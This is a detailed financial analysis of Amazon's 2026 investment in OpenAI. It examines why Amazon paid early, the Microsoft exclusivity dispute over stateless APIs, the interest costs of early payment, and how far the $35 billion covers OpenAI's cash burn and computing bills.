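Under the contract, OpenAI had two business days after a milestone to give notice, and Amazon then had five to pay. If both companies met those deadlines, a compulsory payment in the last week of July implies that a milestone was reached between 16 and 24 July. If the $21.3 billion arrived in several batches, the compulsory part would have been even smaller.

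OpenAI did come close to one publicly known target around then. According to PYMNTS, news broke on 29 July that ChatGPT was approaching 1 billion weekly users, seven months later than OpenAI had first projected. OpenAI had not quite reached that target, and nothing connects it to Amazon's payment, though a user count would be easy to write into a contract.

So the $13.7 billion was very probably voluntary. The $21.3 billion probably was too, but that conclusion depends mostly on the Financial Times and its unnamed sources. Amazon had the right to buy more shares as soon as it completed the first purchase on 31 March, and it apparently did not use that right in April. Microsoft agreed on 27 April to drop its exclusive right to resell OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026).

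## The explanation that a dispute with Microsoft had to end first

Until late April 2026, Microsoft had a contract with OpenAI that might have stopped AWS from selling products built on OpenAI's models. One explanation for the timing of Amazon's payments is that Amazon held back the $35 billion until Microsoft gave up any right to block those products.

Amazon had good reasons to wait. Amazon's 8-K (2026) describes the Joint Collaboration Agreement as the contract that would bring services using OpenAI's models to AWS. If Microsoft had won a court order against those services, Amazon might have been left with $50 billion of OpenAI shares and few such services to sell. Its chip business could have suffered too, because OpenAI planned to use the 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity partly to run the same products (OpenAI, 2026). Waiting would not have raised the price Amazon paid for the shares,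 which was fixed until the end of 2028. It also gave OpenAI, which needed the cash, a reason to settle with Microsoft quickly.

### Microsoft's rights before the Amazon deal

Microsoft had rights over where OpenAI bought its computing power and, separately, over who could sell access to OpenAI's models. The restrictions on buying computing power ended first.

In 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider, according to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) dates the exclusivity to 2023 and reports that the companies dropped it in January 2025. By then OpenAI needed more computing power than Microsoft was willing to build.

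Microsoft still had a *right of first refusal*, so OpenAI had to offer it new computing business before going to another supplier. OpenAI also could not develop products jointly with other companies. Both restrictions ended in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured itself as a for-profit company. In exchange, GeekWire reported, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. That is nearly twice the $138 billion it has promised AWS. After the restructuring, Microsoft held 27 per cent of OpenAI and was entitled to 20 per cent of its revenue.

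OpenAI signed its first big contract with AWS the following month. The contract supplied OpenAI with processors to train and run its own models, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. 张 credits the April 2026 renegotiation with letting AWS supply computing power to OpenAI, but AWS had already been free to do that for months. It still could not sell its own customers ordinary access to OpenAI's leading models.

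### Stateless and stateful products

The October agreement still required any product that OpenAI offered as an API to run on Azure, while "non-API products", in the contract language that 3DTested quotes, could run on any cloud.

On 27 February, the day of the Amazon deal, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that Azure remained the exclusive cloud for *stateless* APIs, including any stateless requests arising from OpenAI's work with Amazon (OpenAI, 2026). Frontier would also stay on Azure. They added that their agreements had "always contemplated" collaborations like the one with Amazon.

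An ordinary chatbot is stateless, even though it seems to remember what the user told it. When someone asks a fourth question, the software resends the whole conversation to the model, which processes the first three questions and answers along with the new one.

A stateful system stores its work between requests, so an agent processing an invoice can wait days for a manager's approval and then continue. But the agent relies on a model that stores nothing between requests, so at each step the stateful software has to gather the stored details and send them to the model in a new request. On its own, that request looks much like the stateless kind that Microsoft had exclusive rights to host.

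According to TechSpot, Microsoft argued that nobody could practically build a business system on this scale without relying on stateless requests. OpenAI maintained that the restriction covered only stateless access, and that it could build other products with outside companies as long as it did not offer them mainly as APIs. According to Particle News's summary, a person familiar with OpenAI's thinking told the Financial Times that the arrangement gave no backdoor access to the stateless mode.

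The joint statement offered one solution, sending the model requests to Azure, but Amazon would then have been selling an agent service that depended on its biggest cloud rival's computers. It was also unclear how much of Frontier would run on each company's cloud. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, customers who bought Frontier through Amazon would use it on Amazon Bedrock, but Microsoft and OpenAI had just said that Frontier would stay on Azure.

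Microsoft had a good technical point, but a court would have had to decide what the contract meant by an API product. The full contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which company would have won.

### The reported threat to sue

On 18 March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against OpenAI and Amazon. Tanna (2026) summarised the story for Reuters in *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports*, but Reuters could not immediately verify it. Microsoft executives reportedly thought that offering Frontier through AWS would violate the spirit of their agreement with OpenAI, if not the letter. "We will sue them if they breach it," said a person familiar with Microsoft's position. The companies were in talks to settle the matter before Frontier's launch.

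Microsoft did not deny the report. In a statement quoted by TechSpot, it said it was confident that OpenAI understood the importance of "living up to" its legal obligations. This was less friendly than the joint statement three weeks earlier, in which Microsoft said it was "excited to see" what OpenAI and Amazon would build.

Still, Microsoft had reasons to avoid court. One of the newspaper's sources suggested that Microsoft might hesitate to sue because regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union were already examining its cloud licensing. It was also a large shareholder in OpenAI. If a lawsuit had ended the Joint Collaboration Agreement, Amazon's commitment to invest another $35 billion in OpenAI would have ended too, and Microsoft's stake would probably have lost value.

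BTW Media found no sign that Microsoft had sued. It also pointed out that the "$50 billion" in the headlines was Amazon's investment, not the value of the disputed cloud contract. Microsoft's reported complaint was about how AWS would distribute Frontier, and none of the coverage suggests that Microsoft objected to Amazon buying shares.

Amazon paid its first $15 billion on 31 March, 13 days after the report, while the dispute was still open. This is weak evidence against the Microsoft explanation, because that payment had a fixed due date and Amazon may have had no right to withhold it.

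### What changed for AWS in April

Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement on 27 April. Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) published the same terms, which changed the arrangement as follows:

| Subject | Before | From 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless access to OpenAI's models | Only on Azure | On any cloud |
| OpenAI's own products, including Frontier | Hosted on Azure | On any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
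| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |

The main change for AWS was that it could now sell ordinary access to OpenAI's models. The argument over the Stateful Runtime Environment also became moot, because it no longer mattered whether a product made stateless requests underneath. But OpenAI's products still come to Azure first unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need, and the companies did not say how long a head start Azure gets.

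Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported that, in exchange for an end to the exclusivity, OpenAI would give up its share of revenue on the OpenAI products Microsoft resells. Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026) described the change as a bet that OpenAI could win more business customers by selling through the cloud they already used, which for many companies is AWS.

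Microsoft may even profit from those sales. Before April, its share of OpenAI's revenue included money that OpenAI earned through other clouds. If that rule still applies, Microsoft gets 20% of what OpenAI earns through AWS, until the payments reach the cap.

On 28 April, AWS announced that it would offer OpenAI's models. Its chief executive, Matt Garman, told Bloomberg that customers had wanted them "for a really long time". Altman appeared by prerecorded video at an Amazon event in San Francisco that day, according to The Independent's *Amazon touts a 'major expansion' with OpenAI as Microsoft ties loosen* (2026). Companies don't usually organize such an event overnight, so Amazon probably knew before 27 April that a settlement was coming.

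The settlement may have mattered less to Amazon than this explanation suggests. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) notes that OpenAI had deals with AWS and Google Cloud before it got Microsoft's official permission. Amazon signed the February contracts without that permission, so it was evidently prepared to take some legal risk.

### Do the hidden conditions refer to Microsoft?

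Some blacked-out terms in the Letter Agreement could concern Microsoft. A lawsuit from Microsoft would fit the visible clues about the Specified Event. The two hidden conditions on commercial agreements could have required that AWS be legally free to sell the joint products. The lawyers had reason to think about Microsoft's rights, because Microsoft and OpenAI issued their joint statement on the day Amazon signed.

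This explanation is guesswork, because no public document connects the hidden conditions to the dispute. The visible text of the letter Amazon filed mentions Microsoft only once, in the definition of "Affiliate", which lists it with SoftBank, Nvidia and Amazon's subsidiary as investors that do not count as part of OpenAI's corporate group.

A closing condition about Microsoft would show that Amazon had worried about the dispute, but it would not explain why Amazon then paid voluntarily. The closing conditions let Amazon refuse to buy when OpenAI had the right to demand the money. If the Financial Times was right that OpenAI had neither listed nor reached the milestone, OpenAI had no such right in the spring of 2026. Amazon could therefore have kept its $35 billion in April without relying on any hidden condition, and Microsoft's retreat did not oblige it to pay.

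### Does the timing fit?

The order of events fits this explanation. Amazon apparently bought no more shares before the settlement, and it made both later payments in the months afterward.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Amazon could not start buying the Commitment Shares until it completed its first purchase on 31 March, and Microsoft settled on 27 April. That left only 27 days in which Amazon could have paid early and seemingly chose not to. A company that had always planned to spread its payments over the spring and summer might easily have bought nothing in the first four weeks.

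Most of the support for the explanation therefore comes from unnamed people who told the Financial Times that Amazon agreed to the full amount only after the renegotiation. They may well have known, but only one newspaper is known to have spoken to them. Their account also leaves some doubt about whether Amazon agreed because of the renegotiation. 张's article goes further and describes the investment as largely dependent on the new Microsoft contract. It is unclear whether the sources said this or the newspaper concluded it.

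The last $21.3 billion is harder to explain this way. If Amazon had been waiting only for the Microsoft dispute to end, and had notified OpenAI on 28 April that it would invest the whole $35 billion, the purchase would have closed on 6 May. Even if OpenAI had used its full 20 extra business days for regulatory reasons, Amazon would have paid by 4 June. It made the final payment in the last week of July, about three months after the settlement.

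Amazon may simply have decided later. According to the sources, it agreed after the renegotiation, but 张 gives no date, so it could have agreed in May or June. If Amazon and OpenAI negotiated over the early payment, they could also have agreed to split it between the second and third quarters, though neither company has disclosed such a schedule.

Amazon may also have wanted the products to be available before it paid in full. OpenAI's models became generally available on Bedrock in June and July, at roughly the same pace as the payments. But nobody involved has linked the two, and the jointly built agent service was still in preview when Amazon finished paying.

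The settlement probably affected when Amazon was willing to start buying. It is much less convincing as the whole reason for the payment, because Amazon could apparently have sold OpenAI's models on AWS from April while keeping its $35 billion. The public terms did not make those sales depend on Amazon paying early.

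## The explanation that early payment served Amazon's own interests

Microsoft's retreat removed a reason for Amazon to wait, but it does not explain why Amazon paid early. The contract let Amazon buy the shares at any time until the end of 2028, at a fixed price and with protection against dilution. By paying in the summer of 2026, Amazon gave up cash and the chance to change its mind, and the visible terms of the contract offered no extra benefit for paying early.

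The payment could still have made sense if Amazon expected a benefit outside the contract that was larger than the cost of paying early.

### What early payment cost

The simplest cost is interest. In March 2026 Amazon borrowed $37 billion by selling notes that fall due between 2028 and 2076, at effective rates of 3.97 to 6.12 per cent. A year's interest on $35 billion at those rates comes to:

- at 3.97 per cent: $1.39 billion
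- at 6.12 per cent: $2.14 billion

The lower figure is the better guide because Amazon was choosing between paying now and paying within the next two and a half years, and short loans usually carry the lowest rates. Using savings instead of borrowing would have cost about the same, since Amazon was earning roughly 3.9 per cent a year on its cash and securities in the second quarter. Over the full 29 months from the end of July 2026 to the deadline, the interest would have been about $3.4 billion.

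The freedom to choose that Amazon gave up is harder to value. Until it paid, Amazon held something close to an *option*, which is a right, but not a duty, to buy at a fixed price. The textbook advice on options over shares that pay no dividends is never to use them early, because waiting saves interest and lets the holder decline to buy if the share price collapses. Amazon had less freedom than an ordinary option holder, since a listing or the secret technological milestone would have forced it to buy. But a failing OpenAI would probably have struggled to achieve either, so Amazon was most likely to keep its right to decline in the cases where it would have wanted to use it.

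An invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose there was a three in four chance that OpenAI would list at the end of June 2027, which would have made Amazon's payment due two weeks earlier, in the middle of June. In the remaining cases it would neither list nor reach the milestone before the deadline, and its shares would lose half their value. If OpenAI listed, waiting from the end of July 2026 to mid-June would have saved Amazon about ten and a half months' interest, or $1.2 billion. If it failed, Amazon would have saved the full $3.4 billion of interest and also avoided paying $35 billion for shares worth $17.5 billion. The average saving from waiting is then:

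0.75 × $1.2 billion + 0.25 × ($3.4 billion + $17.5 billion) = $6.1 billion

If a listing in June 2027 had been certain, waiting would have saved Amazon only the $1.2 billion. The cost of paying early was therefore probably between $1 billion and several billion dollars, depending mostly on how likely Amazon thought OpenAI was to fail. Amazon could have expected to earn that back elsewhere.

### Could Amazon afford it?

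Amazon had enough money to pay early. On 31 March, after paying OpenAI the first $15 billion, it held $143.1 billion in cash and marketable securities, and the remaining $35 billion was about a quarter of that. By 30 June the total had fallen to $123.0 billion, according to the second-quarter results from Amazon (2026). Paying the last $21.3 billion used about 17 per cent of that.

Amazon had also borrowed heavily. Besides the $37 billion of dollar notes, it sold €14.5 billion of euro notes in March, at effective rates of 2.59 to 4.88 per cent. Together these raised nearly $54 billion in the month after Amazon promised OpenAI $50 billion. The similar size is probably a coincidence, since Amazon said the notes were for general corporate purposes and spent $44 billion on property and equipment in the first quarter alone. Its long-term debt almost doubled, from $65.6 billion at the end of 2025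 to $128.9 billion at the end of June. At the end of March it still had an unused $30 billion programme for short-term borrowing and $20 billion of unused main bank credit lines.

However, Amazon was spending its money quickly. In July it raised its 2026 capital spending plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, compared with $128 billion in 2025, according to the Associated Press report *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Jassy blamed the increase mainly on the price of memory chips. Most of the spending is on AI, but it also covers robots and satellites. In *Amazon postQ*, a note for S&P Global, Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026) thought the quarter had strengthened the investment case for AWS while showing how expensive the AI build-out had become.

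The effect is clearest in Amazon's free cash flow, the cash its operations bring in minus its net purchases of property and equipment. Amazon (2026) reported a sharp fall in its third-quarter results:

| Twelve months to | Cash from operations | Net purchases of property and equipment | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2026 | $148.5 billion | $147.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 30 June 2026 | $161.4 billion | $169.0 billion | −$7.6 billion |
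| 30 September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion |

This table excludes Amazon's investment in OpenAI. A stake in another company is neither an operating expense nor property or equipment, so Amazon reports the purchase on a separate line of its cash flow statement, for acquisitions and stakes in unlisted companies. That line totaled $24.4 billion in the second quarter, including $13.7 billion for OpenAI and at least $5 billion for Anthropic. Without the OpenAI investment, free cash flow would have been almost the same, apart from the interest.

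To work out how much cash Amazon used, an investor has to subtract its OpenAI investment from free cash flow separately. Amazon paid all $50 billion in the twelve months to 30 September, when its free cash flow was −$42.4 billion. Subtracting the investment gives −$92.4 billion, before counting Amazon's other investments.

Amazon could clearly afford to pay, but it had other uses for the money. Jassy told investors that even $220 billion of spending would leave AWS short of capacity to meet demand in 2026. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of Amazon's call with analysts, reports that in October he predicted "significantly" higher spending in 2027 and insisted that Amazon could fund it. A company with those plans would normally prefer to keep $35 billion for another year.

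### Securing the shares before the right could lapse

Amazon's right to buy OpenAI shares at $687.69 was valuable if they were worth more than that, and Amazon would have lost it if the Joint Collaboration Agreement had ended. Owning the shares removed this risk. Nobody involved has given this as Amazon's reason, so it is an inference from the contract.

Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported in June that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion, which was some sign that the shares were worth more. If OpenAI could have got that price without issuing more shares, Amazon's $35 billion of Commitment Shares would have been worth about $41.1 billion, a gain of $6.1 billion. Protecting that gain would have been worth even $1.2 billion in interest only if Amazon saw at least a roughly one in five chance of losing the right.

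The risk seems unlikely to have been that high. Amazon was a party to the product agreement and would normally have noticed a serious quarrel before the agreement ended. It could then have bought the shares within six weeks. The risk was also probably greatest before the Microsoft settlement in April, yet Amazon took three more months to finish buying.

### Helping a large customer and promoting Trainium

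Amazon also had a commercial interest in a well-funded OpenAI. OpenAI had promised to spend $138 billion with AWS, and AWS was building capacity years ahead of the revenue. If OpenAI ran short of cash, it might cut its spending or ask for easier terms, and Amazon would be left with data centres planned for a customer that could not pay. Spending $1 billion or $2 billion in interest to reduce that risk could be worthwhile.

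Amazon's interest in selling its Trainium chips strengthens the argument. Customers must adapt their software to the chip, and other companies are more willing to do so once a leading laboratory has done it. In its July results, Amazon promoted Trainium by pointing to the multi-gigawatt commitments of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to 鲍, Jassy said in October that Amazon intended to offer Trainium outside AWS by the end of 2027. Having OpenAI as a successful user by then would help Amazon sell the chip.

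张 has publicly stated a version of this motive, describing Amazon as using its investments in OpenAI and Anthropic to spread Trainium, which competes with Nvidia's processors and Google's AI chips. This explains why Amazon wanted to invest in the two laboratories, but not why it paid OpenAI in July 2026 instead of 2027, when OpenAI was due to start using Trainium on a large scale.

In April Amazon agreed to make up to $20 billion available to Anthropic. None of it was available at first, but Anthropic can draw more as Amazon delivers the computing capacity that the money helps to pay for. A similar schedule would have made sense for OpenAI if the main purpose of Amazon's investment had been to pay for Trainium. Instead, Amazon paid OpenAI the full amount before the main Trainium deliveries began.

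The customer argument is therefore strongest if OpenAI needed the cash for its wider business and Amazon cared about OpenAI's general health. No public evidence shows that OpenAI asked for the money early, though such a request would be ordinary for a company with large bills.

### Competing with Microsoft and Google

Amazon may have paid early to gain OpenAI's goodwill. AWS depends on OpenAI for help that is hard to specify in a contract, such as engineers' time and quick support when a new model does not run well. Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI and still normally gets OpenAI's products first, while Google sells its own Gemini models and rents computing power to OpenAI. Amazon could expect OpenAI to take the early payment into account when deciding whose problems to fix first.

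Amazon could gain a lot from offering OpenAI's models on Bedrock. On the October call, as 鲍 reported, Jassy predicted that six to eight comparable leading models would coexist within two or three years and that most companies would use several of them. He thought Bedrock could become as big as EC2, the computer rental service at the heart of AWS. Without OpenAI's models, Bedrock would be much less attractive to those companies. 张 also described making both laboratories' models available to AWS customers as one of Amazon's aims.

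Events after the payment are consistent with a closer partnership. In October Amazon listed OpenAI among the companies that had signed new AWS agreements since its July results, and by then it had also added several GPT-6 models to Bedrock. But the same list included Meta, Nvidia, Oracle and many others, and Amazon gave no terms. OpenAI also had its own reasons to sell through AWS, which reaches business customers that OpenAI wants. That early payment led OpenAI to treat Amazon better remains an inference. It would be hard to prove even with both companies' records, because such favours are rarely written down.

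### OpenAI's listing plans

An OpenAI stock market listing would have forced Amazon to pay. If Amazon expected one within months, paying early would have looked generous and cost little. Paying three months early, for example, would have cost about $350 million in interest on the $35 billion.

This argument fits the earlier $13.7 billion payment much better than the later $21.3 billion one. Amazon probably made the earlier payment in May or June, while a 2026 listing was still a real possibility. On 25 June Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was considering a delay until 2027 because of volatile technology shares, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026). Amazon finished paying in late July, after the possible delay had become public.

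An expected listing also cannot fully explain either payment. It lowers the cost of paying early, but a company still has no reason to do so unless it wants something from the company it is paying.

The delay may have mattered in a different way, by giving Amazon a reason to pay in July. If OpenAI had been counting on a listing in 2026, the delay postponed both the money from new public shareholders and the $35 billion that the listing would have forced Amazon to pay. Amazon could still provide the $35 billion by buying voluntarily, and it made its last payment about a month after the reports of a delay. This is still a guess, but it would explain the timing, which a wish to support a large customer does not explain by itself.

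OpenAI has since moved further from a listing. In September Altman said that the company would not rush to go public, according to Estrada's Fortune article *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (2026). On 1 December *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the new target was the first half of 2027. OpenAI was meanwhile trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it had hoped.

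The private round was still incomplete in early December. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) put the amount raised at about $11 billion, less than the $15 billion reported in mid-November. If Amazon had kept its money, OpenAI would have been looking for up to $35 billion more in the same market. Amazon could not have known in July how the round would go, but it could have seen that private investors might not fill the gap.

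### How Amazon accounts for the shares

OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange, so Amazon cannot look up their price at the end of each quarter. Amazon first records the shares at what it paid. It changes that value when it can observe a new price, such as when OpenAI sells similar shares to other investors, or when there are signs that the shares have lost value. The change goes into Amazon's profit as non-operating income, although no cash changes hands.

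On 31 March Amazon valued its holdings of this type at $48.1 billion, including $32.0 billion of Anthropic stock. The remaining $16.1 billion covered OpenAI and every other private company in the group, so Amazon evidently still valued its first OpenAI shares at about the $15 billion it had paid.

Later changes can be large, as with Amazon's Anthropic investments. In the second quarter, Amazon reported $53.4 billion of other income, which it attributed mainly to those investments. It did not specify any gain on OpenAI.

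The third quarter apparently brought no big change in OpenAI's value either. Amazon discussed gains on Anthropic in its October results but announced no revaluation of OpenAI. Ordinary taxes can explain the gap between its operating income of $28.1 billion and its net income of $20.7 billion, so an undisclosed gain of many billions is unlikely. The best estimate of the stake's value in Amazon's accounts on 30 September is therefore its cost, about $50 billion.

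That could change in the fourth quarter. If investors have bought shares at a price that values OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, including up to $20 billion of new money, each share that existed after the spring round would be worth about $993. Amazon's 72.7 million shares would be worth about $72 billion, or $22 billion more than it paid. This estimate assumes that OpenAI has issued no other shares. Amazon would also have to adjust for any difference in rights between the new shares and its own.

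A gain of that size would make the investment look good, but it would not show that Amazon was right to pay early. Amazon could have waited until the new round in November, bought the same Commitment Shares at the same price of $687.69, and saved about $400 million in interest.

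## How far $35 billion goes in OpenAI's spending on computing power

Amazon's $35 billion would cover about nine months of OpenAI's cash losses at the 2026 rate. It would pay OpenAI's average AWS bill for about two years, but it is less than 5 per cent of what OpenAI expects to spend on computing power by the end of 2030.

### OpenAI's revenue and losses

OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). The 2026 figure looks achievable. Revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter, about $6.7 billion in the second and $10 billion in the third, so OpenAI needs another $12.6 billion in the fourth. Its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, or $12.5 billion a quarter, at the end of September, according to *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (金融界, 2026).

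The losses are more confusing, because news reports use three different measures. An *operating loss* is revenue minus the costs of running the business. A *net loss* also includes items such as changes in the accounting value of investors' rights to buy shares, which may involve no cash at all. *Cash burn* is the amount by which a company's spending exceeds the cash its business brings in, before counting any money from investors. OpenAI's results look very different on each measure:

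| | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Net loss | $38.5 billion | $21.3 billion |
| Operating loss | $21 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Cash burn | $8 billion | $3.7 billion |

The net loss for 2025 comes from audited accounts that Zitron (2026) published in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The smaller loss, from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), is the $34 billion of costs minus the $13.1 billion of revenue. The $8 billion comes from The Manila Times' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026), which says OpenAI "spent" that amount in 2025. Since costs were $34 billion, it can only be cash burn. The 2026 column comes from 龙 (2026), in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*, a Chinese summary of figures that The Information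 obtained.

Reports also give two different operating losses for the third quarter. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) put the loss at $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of share-based pay. Adding that pay gives the $13.5 billion in Dina's article. Without the share-based pay, OpenAI lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, compared with about $1.50 in the second quarter.

Cash burn is the right measure of how long a sum of money will last. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so to reach its 2026 forecast it would have to average $13.8 billion in each of the other three quarters, nearly four times as much.

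The $45 billion is about 80 per cent more than OpenAI had forecast, but much of the increase may be spending it has brought forward. According to 龙, OpenAI expected in June to burn $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027, a total of $82 billion. The new forecasts for the two years total $85 billion.

That total depends on revenue tripling in 2027. If revenue were 20 per cent below the forecast, at $84 billion, and spending stayed the same, OpenAI would burn $61 billion that year instead of $40 billion. OpenAI's recent figures give some reason for caution. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) says the company reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

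### What OpenAI has spent, promised and planned

Headlines about OpenAI's computing costs often mix bills it has paid, contracts it has signed and plans it may change. The main figures are:

| Status | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Spent | $34 billion | All of OpenAI's costs in 2025 |
| Promised by the end of 2025 | About $665 billion | Cloud computing through 2030 |
| Promised in February 2026 | $100 billion | The AWS expansion, over eight years |
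| Forecast in July 2026 | About $750 billion | Computing power through 2030 |
| Forecast in July 2026 | About $856 billion | Computing power and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 |
| Ambition | 30 gigawatts | Total capacity by 2030 |

The $665 billion is an estimate OpenAI gave its shareholders. Most of it does not appear on the company's balance sheet, because a company normally records a debt for a service only after receiving the service.

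OpenAI has promised much of its spending to three suppliers. fbroker.kz's *Расходы OpenAI на облачные услуги могут достичь к 2030 году $750 млрд* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Wall Street Journal report, listed $250 billion for Microsoft's Azure, $138 billion for AWS (up from $38 billion at the end of 2025) and a contract with Oracle for 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity. If the $665 billion included the full Azure and AWS contracts, about $277 billion was for Oracle and all other suppliers.

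It is unclear how firm these promises are. 龙 treats the $665 billion as money OpenAI must pay even if demand for AI disappoints. But the contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot see what OpenAI would owe if it cancelled. A supplier might also accept smaller payments rather than see OpenAI go bankrupt. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the $665 billion as OpenAI's earlier forecast of its computing costs, so it may include some spending that OpenAI expected but had not yet signed for.

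OpenAI's spending forecasts have changed by far more than Amazon's payment. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030* noted that OpenAI gave investors the $600 billion figure in February, only months after Altman had spoken of $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments. By July the forecast had risen to $750 billion, an increase of more than four times what Amazon had left to pay. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* (2026) quoted the Journal, which attributed the increase to new cloud agreements and reported that the spending had caused tension between Altman and his chief financial officer, Sarah Friar.

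The $856 billion comes from a presentation that OpenAI prepared the same month for a computing deal. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warned that the figure covers infrastructure as well as computing power, so it may not be comparable with the earlier forecasts.

OpenAI will have to raise far less than $856 billion from investors, because its customers will pay for much of that sum and partners are financing much of the construction. When a cloud company builds a data centre with its own money, OpenAI pays to use it over several years. This is how OpenAI's forecast of its total cash burn from 2026 to 2030 could fall from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July, even as its planned spending on computing rose. Amazon's $35 billion is about an eighth of that $278 billion.

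The 30 gigawatts is the least certain item in the table. Parekh estimates that a gigawatt of AI computing capacity costs at least $50 billion to build, so 30 gigawatts would cost about $1.5 trillion. At that price, $35 billion would pay for 0.7 gigawatts, about a third of the Trainium capacity that OpenAI has promised to rent.

### How many months the money covers

OpenAI and AWS have not published a payment schedule for their contracts, but an even spread gives a rough average:

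- November 2025 contract: $38 billion ÷ 7 years = $5.4 billion a year
- February 2026 expansion: $100 billion ÷ 8 years = $12.5 billion a year
- Together: $17.9 billion a year

At that rate, $35 billion would pay OpenAI's AWS bills for just under two years. But AWS is only one of its suppliers.

OpenAI has not published its total computing bill for 2026 either, but its other figures give a likely range. In the first quarter, it spent $3.5 billion on cost of revenue, mainly for running models for users, and $8.6 billion on research and development, including training new models. Together these come to $12.1 billion, or $48.4 billion over a full year at that rate. That total includes researchers' pay, but OpenAI's spending has also risen sharply since March.

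The upper end of the range, $80 billion, is OpenAI's expected revenue of $35 billion plus its expected cash burn of $45 billion. That is roughly all the money OpenAI will pay out in 2026, including for salaries, offices and advertising, so its computing bill must be smaller unless it is putting off large payments to suppliers.

| Yearly amount | How long $35 billion lasts |
|---|---|
| Average AWS bill: $17.9 billion | 23 months |
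| Cash burn forecast for 2027: $40 billion | 10.5 months |
| Cash burn forecast for 2026: $45 billion | 9.3 months |
| Running models and research, at the first-quarter rate: $48.4 billion | 8.7 months |
| All cash spending in 2026: about $80 billion | 5.3 months |
| Average of the $750 billion forecast over five years: $150 billion | 2.8 months |

Amazon's $35 billion would therefore pay for about five to nine months of OpenAI's computing in 2026. The $150 billion in the last row is nearly twice what OpenAI will spend on everything that year, so it is a poor guide to current computing costs, but it shows how quickly OpenAI expects its bills to grow.

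Cash burn is the most useful figure for judging how much longer the payment lets OpenAI operate, since customers already pay for part of the computing. Amazon's $35 billion would have lasted almost 17 months under the June forecast, which put cash burn at $25 billion for 2026, but it would last less than eight months at the average rate that the latest forecast implies for April to December.

### Paying before the capacity arrives

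Spreading the payments evenly probably overstates what OpenAI will pay AWS in the first few years. All the capacity under the November 2025 contract was due by the end of 2026, but Amazon expects OpenAI's use of the 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity to begin ramping up only in 2027. Cloud customers usually pay for capacity once they can use it, so the largest bills should come later.

Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI pays $5.4 billion a year under the older contract. Under the newer one, it pays nothing in 2026, $5 billion in 2027, $10 billion in 2028 and the rest in equal yearly amounts over the following six years. If OpenAI had set aside Amazon's $35 billion at the end of July 2026 to pay AWS, the money would have lasted nearly three years, until about May 2029.

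OpenAI is very unlikely to leave the money untouched for that long. No known public document reserves it for AWS, or even for computing. In the February announcement, OpenAI said it needed computing power, distribution and capital, and wrote that the new partnerships would "strengthen our balance sheet". Money from different investors is also interchangeable once it is in the same bank account. In the first quarter, research and running models made up about four fifths of OpenAI's costs, so most of Amazon's money will probably go to computing and the people who work on it.

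The simplest use of the $35 billion is to pay current bills. Microsoft, Oracle and other suppliers were already providing computing power in 2026, and OpenAI's cash burn rose sharply in the second half of the year. OpenAI could easily spend the full amount before the Trainium capacity is fully running.

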